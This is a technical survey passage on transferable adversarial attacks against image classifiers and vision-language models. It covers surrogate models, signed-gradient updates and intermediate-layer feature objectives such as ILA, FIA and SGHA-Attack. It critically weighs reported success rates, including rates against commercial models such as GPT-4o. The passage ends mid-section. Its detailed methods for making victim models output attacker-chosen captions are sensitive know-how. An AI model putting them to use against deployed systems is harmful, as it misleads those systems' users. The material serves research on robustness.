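# Intermediate-layer feature alignment and the transfer of adversarial examples between different models

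## Background: transfer between models and the layers of a vision encoder

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The image looks much the same to a person. Computing the change normally requires access to a model's parameters and to how its output responds to each pixel. But the changed image often misleads other models too, including ones whose internals the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it is why adversarial examples matter for commercial systems, whose makers keep the parameters private.

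Many attacks on models that describe images steer only the vision encoder's final output. Another family of methods also steers the outputs of intermediate layers at several depths, both for the whole image and for its regions. Papers on these methods usually call this "aligning" features, which means pulling one list of numbers towards another and has nothing to do with an AI system's values. Whether steering intermediate layers as well gives better transfer than steering the final output alone is harder to settle than the headline success rates suggest, partly because those rates depend so much on the choice of models and on the scoring.

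### Surrogates, victims and budgets

The attacker computes the adversarial example using the gradients of a surrogate model. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error would change if that value changed. The attacker then gives the finished example to the victim model, without using that model's internals. Attackers often use several surrogates at once, called a surrogate ensemble, on the theory that a change that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead the victim too.

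Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and separate them from attacks that repeatedly query the victim model and adjust to its answers. A pure transfer attack sends the victim nothing until the final test. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested two versions of one attack on the commercial models GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report success rates of up to 97% when the victim's own answers guided the choice of image regions, and up to 93% when an open model's answers guided it. Only the 93% is evidence about transfer in the strict sense, because that version sent the victim no queries while building the attack.

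The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, and 16/255 allows about 6%. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

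An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong output chosen in advance. For example, if the goal is to make the victim model describe a photograph of a monkey as a baseball player, describing it as a cat does not count. Targeted attacks are harder, and most attack research on vision-language models (models that take an image and produce text about it) concerns them.

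### The signed-gradient update

Nearly all of these attacks run the same loop. Start from the clean image $x$ with true label $y$. Feed the current version to the surrogate $f$ and compute a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and keep only its sign. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of that sign, then pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeat:

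$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Taking one step of size $\epsilon$ this way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and taking many small steps is the iterative version, I-FGSM. The widely used projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related to I-FGSM. A targeted attack uses a loss that measures distance from the target, and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it. In their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones, both within a budget of 16/255.

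The loop works with any loss $L$ whose gradient can flow back to the pixels. An attacker can compute $L$ from the model's predicted class, its last feature vector, or features at any earlier layer. The debate over intermediate layers is mostly about which of these to use.

### From pixels to text

A vision-language model processes images with a vision encoder, which in most of the models discussed here is a vision transformer, or ViT. ViT-B/32 is a small ViT that often serves as a surrogate. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, hence the "32" in its name, and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers by one matrix multiplication. These vectors are the patch tokens. The encoder then adds one more vector, the CLS token, to gather information about the whole image, and marks each patch token with its position.

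The 50 vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mixture of the other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Every layer takes in and outputs 50 vectors of 768 numbers, so an attacker who has the model can read a complete set of features at any depth. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view that shallow layers hold low-level patterns and deeper layers hold meaning. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the CLS token, which it treats as the global feature, from the patch tokens, which it treats as local features.

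What happens after the last layer depends on the use. The best-known surrogates come from CLIP, a system that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training pushes the two to give similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. For this purpose it takes the CLS token from the last layer and multiplies it by a projection matrix. The result, a single vector for the whole image, is the final embedding. CLIP judges similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

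$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the vectors drops out. Papers on attacks often use the cosine distance $D(a,b) = 1-\cos(a,b)$, so that a smaller loss means a better match.

A vision-language model passes the encoder's output to a language model through a module called a projector. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe two common designs. LLaVA uses a lightweight mapping, either a linear layer or a small network, to convert visual tokens into vectors the language model can take as input. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a query-based module, the Q-Former, in which a set of learned query vectors uses attention to select visual information for the language model. In both designs, the language model receives a set of token vectors rather than CLIP's single final embedding.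 An attack that matches only the final embedding therefore relies on the token vectors changing along with it.

Some recent vision-language models pass intermediate features from the encoder directly to the language model. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes this design in Qwen3-VL, an open model. Its language model receives the output of the encoder's last layer, layer 27, and also receives the features from layers 8, 16 and 24 through separate channels.

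Convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, arrange their features differently from ViTs. A layer of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. In early layers, each value depends only on a small neighbourhood of the image, whereas in a ViT information from opposite corners can mix in the first layer. Deeper layers of ResNet-50 have more grids, but smaller ones. For a 224 by 224 image, the network goes from 256 grids of 56 by 56 to 2,048 grids of 7 by 7, then averages each grid to one number and classifies the image from those numbers. It has no CLS token, and its features at different depths can have different shapes.

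### How models differ

Models are heterogeneous when they differ in ways that could stop an adversarial example from transferring. The most obvious difference is architecture, such as a convolutional network versus a transformer. Two transformers can also differ in depth and patch size, so that layer 9 or the third patch of one has no exact counterpart in the other. Patch size also affects the perturbation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that surrogates with patches of 14 or 16 pixels gave finely detailed perturbations, while one with 32-pixel patches better preserved the overall structure.

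Training objectives also differ. CLIP and SigLIP learn from pairs of images and text, while DINOv2 learns from images alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mapped the attention of ten vision encoders on the same image and found visibly different maps. A perturbation concentrated on the regions one encoder weights most may therefore fall on regions that another gives little weight. Projectors can differ too. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, for example, share a vision encoder but, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues, connect it to the language model differently.

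That last case points to a problem with the evidence, because a study can test many victim models that use only a few different encoders. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) tests seven vision-language models. Four of them (LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo) use an OpenAI CLIP encoder, and the other three (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) use EVA-CLIP, a related model trained separately. Wang, Luo and colleagues test six open models, all with CLIP or EVA-CLIP encoders. If the surrogate is also a CLIP model, success on all six is weaker evidence of transfer between different models than it appears. The commercial victims may be more varied, but their makers have not disclosed the encoders.

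### Matching only the final output

The reference point for attacks on vision-language models is AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. The attacker picks a target caption $c$, such as "a man flies his kite in a park". Write $\phi$ for the surrogate's image encoder and $\psi$ for its text encoder, both including the final projection. One version of the attack moves the image's embedding towards that of the caption:

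$$L_{\text{text}} = 1-\cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}),\, \psi(c)\big).$$

The other version first has a text-to-image generator draw a picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ of the caption, and then matches image to image:

$$L_{\text{image}} = 1-\cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}),\, \phi(x_{\text{tgt}})\big).$$

The attacker minimises one of these two losses with the signed-gradient loop. Zhao and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. Both losses are forms of final-output matching, because they directly constrain the surrogate's last representation but none of the layers before it.

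Zhao and colleagues found that matching the image transfers better than matching the caption. Later reruns mostly support this ranking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues attacked LLaVA, matching the caption produced the target meaning on 27.6% of examples and matching the image on 61.0%. But success rates differ widely between studies. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) ran the same image-matching attack at the same budget on a LLaVA of about the same size (13 billion parameters) and got 3.6%, even though their scoring gives half credit when the attack fools the model but misses the target meaning.

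Such a wide gap between nominally identical experiments probably has to do with the surrogate. Xie and colleagues used a CLIP ViT-B/16, while Wang, Luo and colleagues also used larger surrogates, of ViT-L and ViT-G size. LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, so if the surrogate for that row closely matched it, much of the 61% reflects that similarity. This is a guess, since other differences in set-up could contribute, but it is a good reason to check which surrogate was used before trusting any transfer figure.

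### Overfitting to the surrogate

Overfitting here means that the attack exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models lack. For their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues used plain I-FGSM to compute untargeted adversarial examples for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, then tested them on other classifiers. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, but 17.7% on Inception-v3, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a ViT.

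Those numbers alone do not prove overfitting, because the ViT may just be hard to fool. The same benchmark allows a better test, which keeps the victim models fixed and varies how hard the attacker optimises on the surrogate. The one-step attack, FGSM, fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, only 49.2% of the time, but it fooled Inception-v3 (32.8%) and the ViT (11.9%) more often than the iterative attack did. Splitting the same budget into ten steps doubled success on ResNet-50 and nearly halved it on Inception-v3. Some of this difference may come from the size of the perturbation, because a single full step pushes almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget, whereas ten small steps can partly cancel out. Even so, higher success on the surrogate and lower success on other models is what we would expect from overfitting.

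Something similar happens in vision-language attacks. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching embeddings. Some crop the images at random on each step, and one always matches the whole adversarial image to the whole target. The whole-image version reached the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates, which is what its loss rewards, but had the lowest success rate on the victims. A low surrogate loss is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and most of the methods that go beyond final-output matching start from that observation. Some transform the input or smooth the gradient, and others put objectives on internal layers.

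### How success is scored

For classifiers the scoring is simple. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples for which the victim's predicted label differs from the true one:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\big].$$

An attack counts as a success when the victim model's prediction differs from the true label, even if the model would have misclassified the clean image anyway. Where success rates are as low as 7.5%, ordinary errors could make up part of them.

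A vision-language model returns free text, so evaluating a targeted attack means deciding whether, for example, "a person in a field holding a string" matches "a man flies his kite". Early work used the CLIP score, the similarity between the victim's text and the target text under CLIP's text encoder. Xie and colleagues objected that a rise in this score from 40% to 45% does not show whether the attack worked. They instead had a language model award 1 if the victim's text matches the target, 0.5 if the text is unrelated to the original image but also misses the target, and 0 if the attack failed. They define the targeted success rate as the average score, so an example that misses the target can still add half a point. The fooling rate is the share of examples that score 1 or 0.5. Their own attack on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had a targeted success rate of 12.3% and a fooling rate of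 24.3%, which implies that only about 0.3% of examples fully matched the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues adopt the language-model judge but evidently count only full matches as targeted successes, since some of their targeted rates are far below half the fooling rate.

Li and colleagues used a similarity threshold instead. The victim describes the adversarial image and the target image separately, and a language model acting as judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Jia and colleagues used the same procedure but raised the threshold to 0.5. Under the judge's instructions, which Jia and colleagues reproduce, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar, while a score of 0.5 or higher requires the same subject. The judge is also instructed to ignore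 fine detail. For the same images and victim answers, the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack on GPT-4.1 falls from 95.6% at a threshold of 0.3 to 77.3% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.7 and 12.1% at 0.9.

To check the language-model judge, Li and colleagues also labelled each target image by hand with a few keywords and counted how many appeared in the victim's description. They used GPT-4o to match the keywords and reviewed a fifth of its decisions themselves. Their attack, M-Attack, has since become a standard baseline, so its results on a single victim show how much the choice of scoring rule can change the reported figure. All the figures below are for GPT-4o at a budget of 16/255 with 300 steps, though the sets of images differ between papers.

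| What counts as success | Scored by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | Li and colleagues | 95% |
| Similarity above 0.3 | Jia and colleagues | 86.8% |
| Similarity above 0.5 | Jia and colleagues | 60.3% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | Jia and colleagues | 38.8% |
| At least one keyword present | Li and colleagues | 82% |
| All keywords present | Li and colleagues | 13% |
| Judge finds the original meaning lost | Wang, Luo and colleagues | 87% |
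| Judge finds the target meaning present | Wang, Luo and colleagues | 47% |

The threshold also affects how much better one objective appears to transfer than another. On GPT-4o, the method of Jia and colleagues outperforms M-Attack at every threshold they report, but its lead is 8 percentage points at 0.3, about 15 at 0.5, 19 at 0.7, and under 7 at 0.9, where both attacks mostly fail.

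## Objectives on internal features: pushing away and pulling towards

An attacker who puts a loss on a surrogate's internal features must first decide where those features should go. Feature disruption pushes them away from the clean image's features, with no particular destination. Intermediate-layer alignment pulls them towards the features of a target, usually a picture of whatever the attacker wants the victim to see. Write $f_l(x)$ for the surrogate's features at layer $l$. In the simplest versions, the attacker maximises the first of these distances or minimises the second:

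$$d_{\text{push}} = \lVert f_l(x_{\text{adv}})-f_l(x)\rVert_2, \qquad d_{\text{pull}} = \lVert f_l(x_{\text{adv}})-f_l(x_{\text{tgt}})\rVert_2.$$

Pushing features away from their original values is much easier than pulling them towards a target. A vector of 768 numbers can move in any direction from its starting point and its distance from that point grows, but its distance to the target reaches zero at only one point. Pushing therefore suits untargeted attacks, and pulling suits targeted ones. The choice of layer is separate from the choice of objective. AttackVLM's image matching, for example, also pulls features towards a target, but only at the last layer.

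The literature often groups attacks that push features away from the original with attacks that pull them towards a target. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define "feature disruption" attacks as those that aim to push features away from the original, but include the Activation Attack, which pulls features towards a target image. The Activation Attack had a lower untargeted success rate than a plain iterative attack, which they attributed to its using only a feature loss. But FIA, one of the two best methods in the same comparison, also optimises only a feature loss. It seems at least as likely that the Activation Attack did badly because it was not designed for untargeted success. The distinction matters for transfer because a higher fooling rate from pushing is weak evidence that pulling will raise the targeted success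 rate.

### Disruption with and without a direction

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced an attack known as TAP. It keeps the ordinary classification loss $L$ and adds two terms:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; L(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\big\lVert T(f_l(x))-T(f_l(x_{\text{adv}}))\big\rVert_2+\eta\,S(x_{\text{adv}}-x).$$

The middle term is the push distance, summed over layers. Zhou and colleagues used every layer of most surrogates, and selected layers of the very deep ResNets. They first scale each layer's features to between 0 and 1, so every layer counts about equally. The function $T$ then takes square roots, which stops a few large values from dominating. For example, 0.81 and 0.01 become 0.9 and 0.1. The last term, $S$, favours smooth perturbations. It averages the perturbation over each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and adds up the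 absolute values, so neighbouring changes of opposite sign cancel and add nothing to $S$. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network's convolutions would smooth out such fine noise anyway.

They give two reasons for the middle term. In a deep network, the gradient of the classification loss can become very small by the time it reaches the pixels, and the gradient of a loss on an intermediate layer passes through fewer layers. They also expect a large change in the features to produce a large change in the output, though only "with high probability". Keeping the classification loss also helps the attack start, which they do not discuss. At the clean image, the push distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction, so an attack using that term alone would first need a small random change to the image.

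TAP counts any change at any layer as progress, including changes that do nothing to the prediction. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) works at one layer and favours one direction. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, published a first version, and Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, simplified it. The attacker begins by running an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM, which gives an adversarial image $x'$. The change that $x'$ causes at layer $l$ becomes the guide:

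$$v=f_l(x')-f_l(x).$$

A second attack then looks for an image whose feature change extends as far as possible along $v$. That length is the scalar projection,

$$\frac{v\cdot\big(f_l(x_{\text{adv}})-f_l(x)\big)}{\lVert v\rVert_2},$$

and since $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is fixed, maximising the dot product on top is enough. The reasoning is that $x'$ already transfers far better than random noise, so its direction must be roughly right even if it is not the best one. The budget limits how large a change can be in the pixels, but a change of the same pixel size can be much larger at layer $l$. ILA spends the budget on that.

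The 2018 version scored the size of the change and its agreement with the guide separately, using a weight $\alpha$ to balance them. Huang, Katsman and colleagues kept this as an option. It could do slightly better than the plain projection, but the best $\alpha$ differed between models and took a lot of tuning, which the projection didn't need.

ILA's projection objective also has a weakness, since it can score a larger change above one that follows the guide more closely. Suppose the guide points along the first axis of a two-dimensional feature space. A change of $(2,0)$ follows the guide exactly and scores 2, while a change of $(3,2)$ scores 3 even though its direction is about 34 degrees from the guide's.

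### Which features to push, and how far off course

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) objected instead that feature attacks distort features indiscriminately. A classifier uses any signal that helps it, including faint patterns that another classifier never learned. An attack that disturbs those patterns as readily as the object's own features will overfit to the surrogate.

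Their method, FIA, estimates which features matter. It makes $N$ copies of the clean image, each with a random set of pixels blanked out by a mask $M_n$. For each copy it computes the gradient of the true class's score $s_y$ with respect to the features at layer $l$, and it adds these up:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s_y(x\odot M_n)}{\partial f_l(x\odot M_n)}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $C$ scales the result to length 1. A positive entry marks a feature that supports the correct class. The attacker minimises $\sum\bar\Delta\odot f_l(x_{\text{adv}})$, which lowers the supporting features and raises the opposing ones. Masking disturbs fine detail but leaves the object's shape and texture mostly intact. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore expect the gradients of model-specific features to fluctuate and cancel in the sum, and the gradients of the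 object's features to remain.

Their pictures show cleaner gradients, concentrated on the object. But all the masked copies pass through the same surrogate, so the averaging finds features that are stable under masking in that model, and other models may not share those features. The charge of indiscriminate distortion applies to TAP and to an attack called NRDM, which maximises the push distance at one layer. It applies less well to *FDA* (2019), the Feature Disruptive Attack, which already suppressed features that seemed to support the current prediction. FDA judged this crudely, by whether a value lay above the average across channels. ILA does not distort features indiscriminately either, since its guide comes from an attack on the classification.

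FIA and ILA are more similar than their descriptions suggest. The clean image's features are fixed, so minimising FIA's loss is the same as maximising the projection of the feature change onto $-\bar\Delta$. Both methods therefore push the features along a fixed guide, but they obtain that guide differently. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, show that the guides are also related, because ILA's guide is, to a first approximation, a multiple of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the clean image's features.

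The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA, 2022) follows the same approach as FIA but estimates feature importance differently, by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The usual argument for this kind of estimate is that the gradient near the real image can be almost zero even for a feature the model relies on heavily, if the model is already so confident that a little more of the feature makes no difference.

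Li, Guo and colleagues went after the veering. They ran ILA on a small classifier, VGG-19, and measured a cosine of about 0.90 between the guide and the change that ILA actually produced, a deviation of some 26 degrees. That was enough to hurt. Smaller changes made exactly along the guide raised the victim's loss more than ILA's larger change did. (To keep the analysis simple, the victim in this experiment shared the surrogate's lower layers, so it isolates the effect of direction without showing how much it matters between very different models.)

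Their replacement, intermediate-level perturbation decay or ILPD, needs no separate guide. Split the surrogate into a lower part $h$, which produces the features, and an upper part $g$, which turns them into a prediction. The attacker solves

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;L\Big(g\big(h(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(h(x_{\text{adv}})-h(x))\big),\,y\Big).$$

With $\gamma=10$, the upper part receives only a tenth of the change in the features, so the attack has to find a direction that raises the loss even at that reduced strength. The finished image produces the full change, which is ten times larger and in the same direction. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary attack. Very large values are risky because the upper part is nonlinear, so a change ten times larger does not necessarily raise the loss ten times as much. Li, Guo and colleagues used values from 2 to 10.

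ILPD's loss is an ordinary classification loss, calculated at the output. TAP also includes a classification loss, ILA derives its guide from one, and FIA's weights are gradients of the class score. All four methods use the output to determine which internal changes to favor, rather than replacing it with internal features.

### From one target image to a whole class

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), first released in November 2015, began the line of work on pulling. Its method alters a source image to minimise the squared pull distance to an unrelated guide image at one layer, while changing no pixel value by more than about 10 steps out of 255. In a test on 100 pairs at the last hidden layer, the attacked network never gave the altered image its original class, and it chose the guide's class in 95% of cases. The altered image's features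 were often closer to the guide's than any other image's features were, and by several statistical measures they looked like the features of a natural photograph.

Other networks misclassified 54% of the images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The attack pulled images towards the guide on the surrogate but only pushed them away from their original class on other networks, which has been the main difficulty for every alignment method since.

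*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised the idea to any target features and any layer the attacker chooses. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) made the first serious attempt at targeted transfer in this line of work with the Activation Attack, introduced in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Its loss is again the pull distance to one target image at one layer, but it is minimised with signed gradients and momentum (a running total of past gradients that smooths the steps). For the target, they kept a small library of images of each class and chose the one whose features were furthest from the source's.

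Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues state that the attack relies on three assumptions: small pixel changes can move the features far enough to reach the target class's region, the surrogate and the victim have learned similar features, and the target class lies in a similar direction from the source image in both models. An untargeted attack does not need the third assumption, because any wrong class counts as success.

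Attacks using a single target image had success rates that varied with the image chosen and were low on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) replaced the image with a model of the whole class. For each layer and class, they trained a small network to estimate the probability $p(c\mid f_l(x))$ that a set of features came from an image of class $c$. The attacker then raises this probability for the target class. They called this the Feature Distribution Attack, which has the same initials as the Feature Disruptive Attack.

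Their best variant pulls and pushes at once:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;p(y_{\text{tgt}}\mid f_l(x_{\text{adv}}))+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x_{\text{adv}})-f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Adding the push nearly doubled targeted success in one test, from 15.5% to 29.0%, even though $\eta$ was only one millionth. A plausible explanation is that the signed update discards the gradient's size. Once the small network is almost certain of the target class, its own gradient becomes very small, and even a tiny push can determine the sign of the update.

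The same group extended the attack to several layers in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). They summed this objective over as many as five layers with equal weights, and optionally added the ordinary classification loss for the target class. They reintroduced the output loss because, at the layer that transferred best, the estimated class probabilities correlated poorly with the surrogate's final prediction, so attacking that layer alone did not reliably produce the target class even on the surrogate. The strongest versions used both the inner layers and the output.

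### The SGHA objective

Using one small network per class is practical for 1,000 classes, but not when the target can be any caption, such as "a man flies his kite in a grassy park". SGHA-Attack, which Wang, Luo and colleagues published in February 2026 for vision-language models, goes back to using target images, but uses several. It combines a set of reference images, a loss that matches intermediate image features, and a loss that compares intermediate image features with text.

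For the references, a text-to-image generator draws a pool of pictures of the target caption. The attacker keeps the five whose final CLIP embeddings best match the caption's, and gives each a weight

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between picture $k$ and the caption. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues, the weights emphasise the most relevant pictures. With their setting of $\tau=5$, they hardly can. If the best picture's similarity is 0.1 higher than the worst's, its weight is only 2% larger. All five weights are then within a whisker of one fifth, and the "weighted mixture" is in practice a plain average.

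The attacker passes the five references through the surrogate's image encoder $\phi$ and averages their features at each chosen layer:

$$\hat F^{\,l}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,\phi^l(x_k).$$

Averaging the features of the five pictures is appealing because it keeps what they have in common and partly cancels out details such as the colour of one kite or the pose of one man. However, the average need not match the features of any possible image, so the attack may be able to approach its target but not reach it.

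Now let $c^l$ be the adversarial image's CLS token at layer $l$ and $p^l$ its pooled patch feature, the average of its patch tokens. Let $\hat c^{\,l}$ and $\hat p^{\,l}$ be the same two vectors taken from the averaged target. With $D$ for cosine distance, the layer loss is

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\Big(\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,D(c^l,\hat c^{\,l})+\lambda_{\text{spa}}\,D(p^l,\hat p^{\,l})\Big).$$

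For the ViT-B/32 surrogate, $\mathcal L$ contains layers 7, 9 and 11 of 12, and the weights are 1.0 for the CLS token and 0.7 for the patches. Pooling discards the position of each patch, which matters when comparing whole-image and regional matching. Sabour and colleagues and the Activation Attack used Euclidean distance, so the attack had to match both the length and the direction of the target vector. With cosine distance, only the direction has to match, and every term stays between 0 and 2, so layers with large values do not dominate the others. TAP solved that problem by rescaling.

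The references enter at the final layer too, but in a slightly different way. There the attacker maximises the weighted average of five separate cosines:

$$L_{\text{anc}}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}),\phi(x_k)\big).$$

This aligns the embedding with the average of the five reference embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. In the layer loss, the attacker averages the reference features first, without scaling them, so a reference with longer feature vectors has more weight in the average. The final-layer loss cannot reach zero unless all five reference embeddings point in the same direction.

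The complete objective adds the caption-matching loss from AttackVLM and a cross-modal term, $L_{\text{mid}}$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_{\text{anc}}L_{\text{anc}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}}+\lambda_{\text{mid}}L_{\text{mid}}.$$

On ViT-B/32, SGHA-Attack gives its three terms weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The last two terms each sum over three layers, so about 88% of the total weight falls on intermediate features. SGHA-Attack also always matches the final output, so it is not a pure intermediate-layer method. The relevant comparison is between matching the final output alone and matching both the final output and inner layers.

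### Does the cross-modal term mean anything at earlier layers?

The cross-modal term compares the image's CLS token at each chosen layer with the text encoder's features for the target caption at a corresponding depth:

$$L_{\text{mid}}=\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}D\big(c^l\,W_{\text{proj}},\;t^l\,P_{\text{txt}}\big).$$

Here $t^l$ is the vector of the caption's end marker, which CLIP uses to represent the whole text. Image and text vectors inside CLIP are not directly comparable and may differ in dimension, so CLIP's last step projects them into a shared space with the matrices $W_{\text{proj}}$ and $P_{\text{txt}}$. Wang, Luo and colleagues reuse these matrices at layers 7, 9 and 11, and describe the result as supervision "in a shared latent subspace".

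However, CLIP's training gave the matrices this meaning only for last-layer features. Vectors at every layer have the right number of entries, so the layer-7 vectors can be multiplied by the same matrices, but nothing in that training requires the two results to be comparable.

However, each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a direction that represents "kite" at the end may already represent something similar a layer or two earlier. Researchers use this to read a language model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, by applying the final output matrix early. The readings tend to make more sense near the end than in the middle, and in some models they are unreliable enough that researchers train a separate correction for each layer. By analogy, the term is probably meaningful at layer 11 of 12 and doubtful at layer 7.

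This would be easy to check by projecting real photographs and their captions at layer 7 and seeing whether each photograph lands closer to its own caption than to the captions of other photographs. If it does not, then lowering the loss at that layer is not moving the image towards the caption's meaning. Wang, Luo and colleagues report no such check, but they do test the effect of adding the term. It raises targeted success on LLaVA from 27.6% to 62.6% when added to caption matching alone. When the other two parts are already present, it changes targeted success by +0.6 percentage points on UniDiffuser, −1.0 on BLIP-2 and +0.2 on LLaVA, or at most ten images in a test of 1,000.

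Two of those three rates were already above 95%, so there was little room to improve. A better comparison uses the reference images without the layer loss. On LLaVA that combination reached only 66.1%, and adding the cross-modal term lowered it to 65.3%. So the term helps when the attack has no target images but does almost nothing once it has them, even though it carries the largest weight in the objective. The gain it gives alone may come from real agreement with the caption, perhaps mostly at layer 11, or from disturbing the inner layers in a consistent way. Repeating the experiment with one layer at a time, or with the captions shuffled between layers 7 and 9 only, would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the case for SGHA's intermediate layers depends on its image-to-image loss.

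### Other methods that match models or features

Some researchers improve transfer by changing the surrogate before the attack starts. One way is to fine-tune it to match another model, which is also called alignment. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the disagreement $d\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\text{other}}(x)\big)$ over many ordinary images, whereas SGHA-Attack and its predecessors keep the parameters fixed and change only the pixels. Even when the fine-tuning works on intermediate features, it makes two models respond similarly to the same image, while intermediate-layer alignment gives two images similar features in one model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues put such changes to the surrogate in a separate category, "surrogate refinement", along with changes to its architecture and activation functions. An attacker can combine refinement with any of the losses above,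 but a fair comparison of losses then has to use the same refined surrogate for each.

IPGA, which Cao and colleagues published in August 2025, is more closely related. It also pulls an image's features towards a target's, and its name also refers to something intermediate, but it matches the output of the projector. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe it as using representations from projectors such as the Q-Former, and object that it treats the encoder as a single block. The gradient flows back through every encoder layer on its way to the pixels, as it does when the attacker matches CLIP's final embedding, but the loss sets no target for any of those layers. The features IPGA matches are closer to what the language model receives, which could help against victims with a similar projector. LLaVA's projector has no learned queries for a Q-Former's features to correspond to, so IPGA could succeed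 against it only through changes in the encoder's features that affect both kinds of projector.

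## Whole-image and regional matching

SGHA-Attack includes a patch average in its layer loss to represent the image's regions, which is arguably an odd choice because averaging discards their positions. Other methods keep more regional detail, some only at the encoder's last layer. Matching regions and matching at several depths are therefore separate choices, and evidence for one does not support the other.

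### What the two kinds of token carry

Jia, Gao and colleagues take their division into global CLS token and local patch tokens from the paper that introduced vision transformers, and do not test it. Treating CLIP's CLS token as global is reasonably safe, because the training loss depends only on the final version of that token, so anything the encoder needs to tell one caption from another has to end up there. The patch tokens are local only to a degree by the last layer, because self-attention has mixed them at every layer.

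In some victim models, the language model never receives the CLS token. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, drops it and passes the patch tokens from the next-to-last layer to its projector.

### Why not match patch by patch?

The obvious regional loss compares each patch of the adversarial image with the patch in the same position in the target. Write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the patch tokens of the two images and $P$ for the number of patches:

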